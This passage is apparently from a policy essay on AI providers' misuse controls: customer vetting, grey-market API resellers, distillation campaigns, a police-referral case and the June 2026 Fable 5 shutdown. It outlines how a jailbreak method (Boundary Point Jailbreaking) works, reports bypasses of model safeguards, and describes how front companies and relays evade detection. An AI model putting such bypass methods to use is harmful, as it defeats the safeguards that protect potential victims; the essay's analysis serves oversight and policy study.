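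With PSP, OpenAI knows when an account has triggered an alert, such as one for a severe cybersecurity risk. It can then question the customer or suspend the account, but it can't tell whether the alert reflects a real attack. Most alerts are false when the misuse is rare, so OpenAI must either act on an alert it can't check or rely on what the customer chooses to show it.

With EFS, Anthropic's software does the detecting, but Anthropic has not said in its announcement whether it gets a copy of the flag. It presumably still has the classifier results for individual requests, as it does under ordinary ZDR. If it doesn't get the flag, its enforcement would rest on the kind of evidence it called insufficient in June.

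### Stolen credentials at an honest firm

Suppose someone steals a bank engineer's API key. The engineer normally uses it to ask about billing software, but one night the thief starts sending requests to probe other companies' networks. Each request might pass for security testing, but software that compares that night's traffic with the previous week's would clearly show the change.

EFS handles this well. The bank's security team can phone the engineer, learn within minutes that the requests are not the engineer's, and cancel the key. Anthropic's staff could not do that even if they read every request. The bank also has a strong reason to act, since the thief may be inside its systems too.

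Customers may respond to alerts too slowly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now staff the alert queue. Claude broke into systems within hours in the 2025 espionage campaign, so an alert left until morning may come too late for the thief's targets. With PSP, OpenAI could suspend the key overnight based on its own signal. But it might cut off a bank whose hired testers were doing their job, because their work could easily produce a signal with the same category and severity.

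A thief with keys from several firms is harder to catch because each firm would see only its own share of the requests, which might look innocent. Anthropic says that detection has to link activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts, but neither company's announcement makes clear whether the software can compare one customer's records with another's. If it can't, investigators have lost one of their most useful methods because the records are kept separate.

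### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

If the customer is a front company that runs intrusions, EFS sends its flags to the people committing the misuse. They can ignore the flags, and they also learn which of their methods the software detects. A careful group could change its approach until the flags stopped. The records are stored in the group's own cloud account, where it could presumably delete them, though Anthropic could presumably refuse to serve a customer whose storage had stopped working.

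With PSP, a front company can likewise learn how to evade detection, because the customer receives the full alert. But OpenAI also learns of the flag and can close the account without the customer's cooperation. If it wants to see the evidence first, it can ask the customer for it or impose Safety Retention. A wrongdoer would refuse the request, and would know to stop or move elsewhere once it received the written notice that comes before Safety Retention. OpenAI can therefore probably end the misuse, but may never find out what the customer did or to whom.

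The defence of EFS is that such customers should not be on it. Both companies restrict these arrangements to customers they approve, and the banks that helped design EFS are unlikely to be fronts for hackers. Approval is therefore the main safeguard, and it has to catch organisations whose ordinary business causes the harm, such as a consultancy that builds surveillance tools for a security service. Vetting a few hundred large firms is easier than vetting millions of accounts, which is one reason to keep these arrangements narrow. But there is commercial pressure to widen them, and Anthropic is already working to support products that resell Claude to their own eligible customers.

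The common case in between is a rogue employee at an honest firm, or an abusive user of an honest app. EFS may work better than provider review in these cases, because the customer knows who the person is. But it still depends on the customer being willing to act, even when the rogue employee is senior.

### What outsiders cannot check

A promise that staff cannot see customers' data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this point about both designs, because the company's software has to unlock and read the records to scan them, wherever they are stored. When the comparison appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for calling activity unsafe. Keeping the criteria secret is reasonable because attackers would study them, but it also leaves customers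 unable to predict what will trigger a flag. Gogia likewise considers the approach feasible but hard to verify.

Some processors offer a partial remedy by running a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. In remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program, which a customer can check before releasing a decryption key. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes such methods for safety monitoring in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because every new version has a new fingerprint that somebody has to inspect and approve.

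A fingerprint also means little if nobody outside the company has seen the program. *OpenPcc* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier sealed-hardware designs for running AI models. Google published neither the source code nor a finished program for inspection, and Anthropic published only a high-level overview. Neither company promised attestation in its announcement of EFS or PSP.

The announcements also did not include figures for how many patterns the software catches or how many of its flags are false. Nobody outside a customer's security team can tell whether the team acted on a flag. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because it had the conversations. If the same thing happened at an EFS customer, the evidence would be in that customer's cloud, and a firm that discovers an intruder using its account has little reason to publish what happened.

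## Can a provider know who its customers are?

A provider can usually find out who opened an account by asking for documents, though most customers of the big providers never have to show any. Checks range from confirming an email address to reviewing a company's security work, and each proves less than people tend to assume. Finding out who is using the account is much harder. Resellers make money because the person who passes the check doesn't have to be the person who types the prompts. Developers in countries that Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve buy access through resellers every day. Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies have also used resellers to collect millions of answers for training competing models.

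### What each check proves

Most customers go through only the lightest check, in which they confirm an email address, receive a code by text message and enter a card number. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that Anthropic wants the billing address to match. These checks establish that somebody controls an inbox and a phone number and has a way to pay, but not who that person is, because people can borrow, buy or steal all of these. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity-security firm SecureAuth, calls login information "hardly rigorous" in Willing's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (2026).

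The next level is verifying companies. OpenAI introduced this in April 2025 as a condition of access to its most advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. At the time, an organisation verified itself with one person's government ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes separate checks for the business and the person, and some products need only one of them. For a business, OpenAI asks for the legal name and address, and sometimes a tax or registration number and official documents, which it may compare with public records.

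A business check proves that a company exists but doesn't show who owns it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any firm that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks organisations for a name, an address and a registration number. The number may let Anthropic look up the direct shareholders, but a chain of holding companies can hide the indirect owners.

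Checks on individuals use a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Qian dates Anthropic's first requests for these to April 2026, though PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) described them in June as being in preparation. Anthropic can request a check when a user tries to use certain capabilities or after a routine integrity check. It accepts only physical documents, not photocopies, scans or digital IDs. An outside firm, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to decide an appeal.

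OpenAI also asks ordinary users for ID "occasionally", according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and lets each person verify only one account or organisation. That limit may matter more than the ID check itself, because someone who wants a thousand verified accounts needs a thousand people or a thousand convincing fakes.

Matching a face to an identity document proves that a particular person was holding the phone during the check. It doesn't prove that the same person will be writing the prompts next week, or show what they want the model for. It may not even establish nationality, the issue that led to Fable 5 being taken off sale in June, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which many countries issue to foreigners.

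### Vetting for trusted access

In trusted access programmes, providers ask customers what they do for a living. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for verified professionals. It had a single level until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic replaced that level with three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
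| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher can get Defense Access with an ID check and a description of the work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence from a third party, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

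The espionage group of September 2025 would now need a company, staff and paperwork to get the looser safeguards, not just a claim to work for security firms. That should deter most criminals, but an intelligence service can afford to run a small company for a year.

Some conditions depend on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they have security controls such as multi-factor authentication and, for the two upper tiers, background checks. In-house red teams confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic has no obvious way to check this approval for every target.

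Anthropic can enforce other conditions itself. On its own API platform, Defense Access works only with keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't work with keys at all. The two upper tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Otherwise, anyone who stole a verified customer's key would get that customer's privileges. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in an upper tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

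Enrolment normally also requires accepting data retention. The programme covers only cybersecurity, so a vetted penetration tester faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

OpenAI's system has a similar second stage. Some models and programmes require a separate review and a list of approved users, in addition to its identity or business check. OpenAI doesn't explain individual refusals, and its staff can't override a result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. At both companies, people who fail keep the access they already had, so the checks protect the stronger capabilities but leave the ordinary service open to them.

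### Who is behind the account

All of these checks identify the account holder, but a lot of traffic comes from someone else. An app or gateway that resells a model usually gives the provider at most an opaque code for each end user.

Cloud marketplaces put another company between the provider and its customers, and that company has the contract and the billing details. Restoring the direct connection through Anthropic's programme takes several steps. A security team that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also has to open an Anthropic account, then complete a setup step inside its cloud account to prove that it administers that account. Customers who never apply to the programme don't have to take these steps.

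For trusted access, Anthropic deals with hidden end users by not letting them prompt the model. A verified security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. It can use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It can also sell a defensive tool whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model, which rules out most of what people build on an API.

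Shared accounts cause the same problem on a smaller scale. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, and the administrator can't restrict it to the security staff. Flat-rate subscriptions also encourage sharing, because a $200 plan buys far more use than $200 spent on the API. When several strangers share a subscription, they look to the provider like one heavy user with unusually varied requests.

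AI agents will probably make this worse. An agent can start other agents, which can start more, and Mattson says there is "very little standardized way" to detect who is responsible for a request at the end of such a chain.

### The grey market in China

Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access in mainland China. According to Qian, the Chinese government isn't especially keen to stop its developers from using American models, so access is traded openly. The trade runs mainly through "transfer stations", servers outside China that forward a developer's request under an account the operator controls and pass back the answer. Developers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, usually about one yuan (14 US cents) for a dollar's worth of Claude tokens.

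In this trade, some businesses supply accounts, phone numbers or means of payment, others run the relay, and others resell to individuals on shopping sites. Almost none runs the whole chain, so a ban removes only one part of it, and Qian estimates that the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours. Qian also reports, citing informal conversations and desk research, that brokers have responded to identity checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass them in person. There is a documented precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them an online identity. Dealers collected its scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

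Qian gives three explanations for the low prices. Operators get access cheaply by pooling free credits, discounts and shared subscriptions, and sometimes by using stolen cards. They may also swap in a weaker model than the customer paid for, or sell logs of customers' questions and Claude's answers. Some Chinese developers say the real profit comes from the logs, but nobody has verified that operators sell them systematically.

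*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes Qian's evidence as largely interview-based and circumstantial, but other reporting agrees with the outline of Qian's account. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* also found accounts for sale on Taobao and Telegram. It quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company uses identity verification and other evolving systems against unauthorised access. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers abusing free trials and stolen cards with the help of open-source relay software. The same software runs 11 of the 17 services in *Real Money, Fake Models*.

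The size of the market is unknown. According to Qian, Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Chinese users connecting through Singapore could explain this, but a rich city with many technology firms might have led anyway. Qian admits to using Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection without ever triggering an identity check.

### What the proxies actually sell

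*Real Money, Fake Models*, by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, has the most precise numbers on this trade, but people often misread them. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, compared with an average of about 37% through shadow APIs. The researchers identified 17 shadow API services but tested only three. Qian misreads the result as covering all 17 and as proof of model swapping.

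The medical result isn't good evidence of swapping either. The researchers' fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, matched the real Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. They suggest that the operators may have served the right model but cut its reasoning step short to save money, though they couldn't confirm it.

They did find signs of swapping elsewhere. They tested 24 combinations of service and model, and 11 failed the fingerprint test. At two services, the model labeled "GPT-5" most closely resembled a small Chinese open-weight model. In a controlled trial, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false positives can't explain 11 failures. But the researchers found the services through academic code and didn't test any Claude models, so the failure rate may not apply to programmers buying Claude tokens.

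Swapping has one benefit for oversight, since a customer who pays for GPT-5 and gets a small open-weight model hasn't bypassed OpenAI's controls. Requests that do reach Claude still pass through Anthropic's classifiers, whoever sent them. Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same methods as a blocked developer to reach a frontier model without being traced. The biology filters would still run on the terrorist's requests. But a relay mixes many people's requests across many accounts, so the provider loses the user's identity and history, which it needs to catch tasks split across several requests.

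### Sixteen million exchanges

The relays also serve companies that want to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is valuable for training a model to reason.

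The campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long they lasted, but that would be 22 exchanges a day over one month, or seven a day over three. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic later said that the Chinese company Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, or about 27 per account per day. A programmer working with an AI agent can exceed that in a morning, because the agent may send a new request for each file it reads and each test it runs. A cap low enough to stop the average distillation account would therefore cut off many ordinary customers.

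Averages hide a lot of variation. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have handled at least 3,400 exchanges on average, a volume that is easier to notice. But Moonshot made the campaign harder to recognise by using several types of account.

The content of a request reveals little about the customer either. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers probably write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so the provider has to link the accounts first. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Resale networks make such links harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation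 requests with those of unrelated customers.

If relay operators do sell their logs, detection becomes even harder. A developer could buy real programmers' conversations with Claude without sending any prompts itself, and Anthropic would have no distillation pattern to find.

Anthropic identified the companies after the fact from network addresses, observations by other firms, and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has since tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had abused most.

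Outsiders can't check the attribution, and Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and cited the campaigns as a reason for restricting chip exports to China. But OpenAI has complained too. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Some critics called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, since AI developers train on other people's copyrighted work. Qian objects that the White House and Anthropic both wrote about proxy networks as if Chinese laboratories had designed them for distillation, when most of the customers are students, programmers and hobbyists.

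The accusations matter for control because all three companies publish model weights. If Claude's answers improved those models, then Anthropic's failure to identify some of its customers helped produce substitutes that it can't monitor or withdraw. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

### The allegation about Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Kratsios wrote that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew.

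Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a joking reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xia. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by creating a frontier model in 15 days.

The joke is partly right, but it relies on incomplete dates. Fable 5 was first on sale from 9 to 12 June, so Moonshot could have begun collecting answers about five weeks before K3 appeared. A developer can also train a model for months on other material and use a rival's answers only in the last stage, to improve its reasoning or programming. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable was K3's main source, but Moonshot could still have used its answers late in training. If Anthropic's February account is right, Moonshot's earlier exchanges with Claude would have been available for much longer.

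Others doubted the allegation too. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). However, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model "somewhat distilled", while attributing many of its gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

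I think it's plausible that Moonshot made some use of Claude's outputs, given the February account. The specific claim about Fable relies on the US government's word, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much any distillation contributed to K3.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that even if the allegation is true, Washington is blaming the wrong thing. The alleged conduct is fraudulent use of an API, and the API's owner can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can. Stout adds that restricting open-weight models would protect companies from the consequences of their own weak security. Stout is right that nobody is better placed than the provider to detect this fraud, but relay networks are designed to obscure those signals, and they also spread their traffic over several cloud platforms.

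Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, were possible responses. Stout points out that listing a company would not stop anyone in the US from downloading K3.

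## How quickly and precisely can access be cut off?

A provider can refuse a single request in the middle of a conversation, and in June 2026 Anthropic cut off everyone's access to its two strongest models in under five hours. Cutting off only one person or one kind of customer is harder, because the provider has to know who is using the model, and it often doesn't.

### From one request to a whole model

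Providers have six main responses to misuse. The first five run roughly from narrow to broad, and the last works outside the service altogether.

| Response | Who feels it | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Block or reroute a request | One user, for one answer | Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model during the conversation |
| Suspend an account | Everyone who uses the account | Anthropic took ten days to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them |
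| Update a classifier | Everyone whose requests resemble the misuse | Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks |
| Restrict a feature or a group of customers | Everyone without approval | Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| Withdraw a model | All its users | Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of a government order |
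| Alert the authorities | One person, outside the service | OpenAI contacted Canadian police about a user only after a mass shooting |

Software takes the first of these steps by itself. People have to decide on most of the others, which is slower.

Suspending an account is precise only if one person uses it. Updating a classifier also stops people the provider has never identified, but it blocks honest users who make similar requests.

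Feature restrictions also block honest users. When Fable 5 returned to sale in July, Anthropic said it expected to block penetration testing and exploit development until it had better ways to limit these uses to people it trusted.

Cutting off one customer is easy when the provider already has a short list of them. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to end access to Mythos for a telecommunications company that officials reportedly suspected of ties to China. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), and no other customer had to lose access.

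### When a provider tells the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a staff member at a local school, and died by suicide. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, human reviewers then checked the account against OpenAI's rules and closed it. They did not refer it to the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for a referral. Canada's federal police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm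 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI staff had disagreed at the time about whether to call the police (TechCrunch, *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*, 2026). In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court, alleging that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was because they haven't seen the conversations, which the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

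The ban closed one account but had no effect on the person. The shooter had also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

There are reasons to set a high threshold for police referrals. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, reports that OpenAI has said frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Also, if 500 million people use a chatbot and reviewers find one in 100,000 of them alarming in a given year, that would be 5,000 people, nearly all of whom would never attack anyone.

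OpenAI's old test required details that people rarely type. Its new criteria cover users who may be about to commit an attack even if they never mention its target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and O'Leary promised the Canadian police a direct contact at the company. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many other accounts would meet the new criteria. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since the police would have had to judge the same conversations eight months before it happened.

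The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If it wins the order, a court will have a say in a decision that OpenAI has so far made under its own policy.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

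Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

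Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Its researchers told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1pm Eastern Time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

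At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone and left its older models running. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply at 9:57pm and an error at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

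According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but officials at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, judged its first changes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026) counted more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then through the cloud companies. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its strongest models before release and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

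### Was the bypass dangerous?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing either to fix it or to pull the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also gives Anthropic's account, in which a tester found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7.

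Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic chose to show her the report and ran the comparison of models itself, so neither her assessment nor the comparison is fully independent. But a group of security experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue.

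The officials' answer concerned the model more than the bypass. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

So the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic had good evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but that doesn't show what a better one might unlock. The worry about a better bypass had some basis. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and longer tasks within days.

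The government's reasoning is also unclear. If officials feared future bypasses, a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique was an odd reason to let the model return. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with shutting the model down. Perhaps the promises of early access and cooperation mattered more than the classifier, but the government hasn't explained its decisions in detail.

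### Quick to stop, slow to restart

The technical part of the shutdown was fast. Willison's access ended between two checks about a minute apart, so most of the four-and-a-half-hour delay probably went to deciding and preparing. That delay is still long if the danger is real. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often broke into a system in less time.

The nationality rule may have done what Lutnick wanted, though it looks like a badly aimed attempt at precision. When Amodei called to say that the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Export law gave Commerce power only over foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not apply the order to foreigners alone, so it cut off Americans too.

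Checking passports would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out that a customer's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a restricted model. A French engineer at an American firm could use Fable without opening an Anthropic account. The firm would have to check its own staff and software, including any tool that switches automatically to the newest model.

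The partial return on 26 June was much more precise because Lutnick stopped sorting people by nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that approved organisations could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign staff got access too. A list of about a hundred known customers is manageable, but the same method would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

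A provider can restore a hosted model after withdrawing it because it still has the weights. But restoring these models took more than 18 days, and Fable 5 came back slightly different. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and basic biology questions. Companies that had built Fable into their products had meanwhile found another model, and Greenberg Traurig warned that even a replacement might need new checks against customer contracts and industry rules.

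Foreign customers also learned that Washington could switch off a model they depended on. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, the next shutdown will have less effect.

### Is an answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Greenberg Traurig called this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

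It isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything, because foreign users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answer as a release, since Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't qualify. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

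The best argument for Commerce is probably distillation, which makes selling a model's answers a little like handing over the model. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count it as a release when a foreigner in the United States is given the finished program.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count. But that would be a better justification for blocking dangerous answers than for banning all use. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

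A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the question for another case.

The order has influenced other developers anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An executive order of 2 June lets developers show the government a strong model up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary. When one congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July only after the government had previewed them.

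Shevlane responded to fears about the power of AI companies by arguing that governments could regulate their decisions about access. In June the US government did so, by private letter and without published standards. Anthropic objected to the method, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

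### A scale for jailbreaks

Disputes like this will probably recur, because jailbreaks have become easier to find. CNAS describes a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK institute developed in February 2026 and which needs no access to the model's weights. An attacker randomly scrambles the text of a batch of forbidden prompts until some get past the safeguards. The attacker then adjusts a piece of added text to raise the share that gets through, while gradually removing the scrambling until the original prompts work as written. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the model stayed on sale.

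Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Cyber Jailbreak Severity runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things:

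- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. Output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it, scores 4.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on. A trick that works on one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the trick into a working attack.
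- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the trick. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores 0.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance when a narrow trick has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

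Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This seems right for judging a single jailbreak, but it also means that more jailbreaks of hosted models will score zero as open-weight models improve.

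By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0. That score would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour only if the government had accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models. The scale would offer little support to an official who feared what a small bypass might lead to, because its scores mainly reflect what the bypass has already done.

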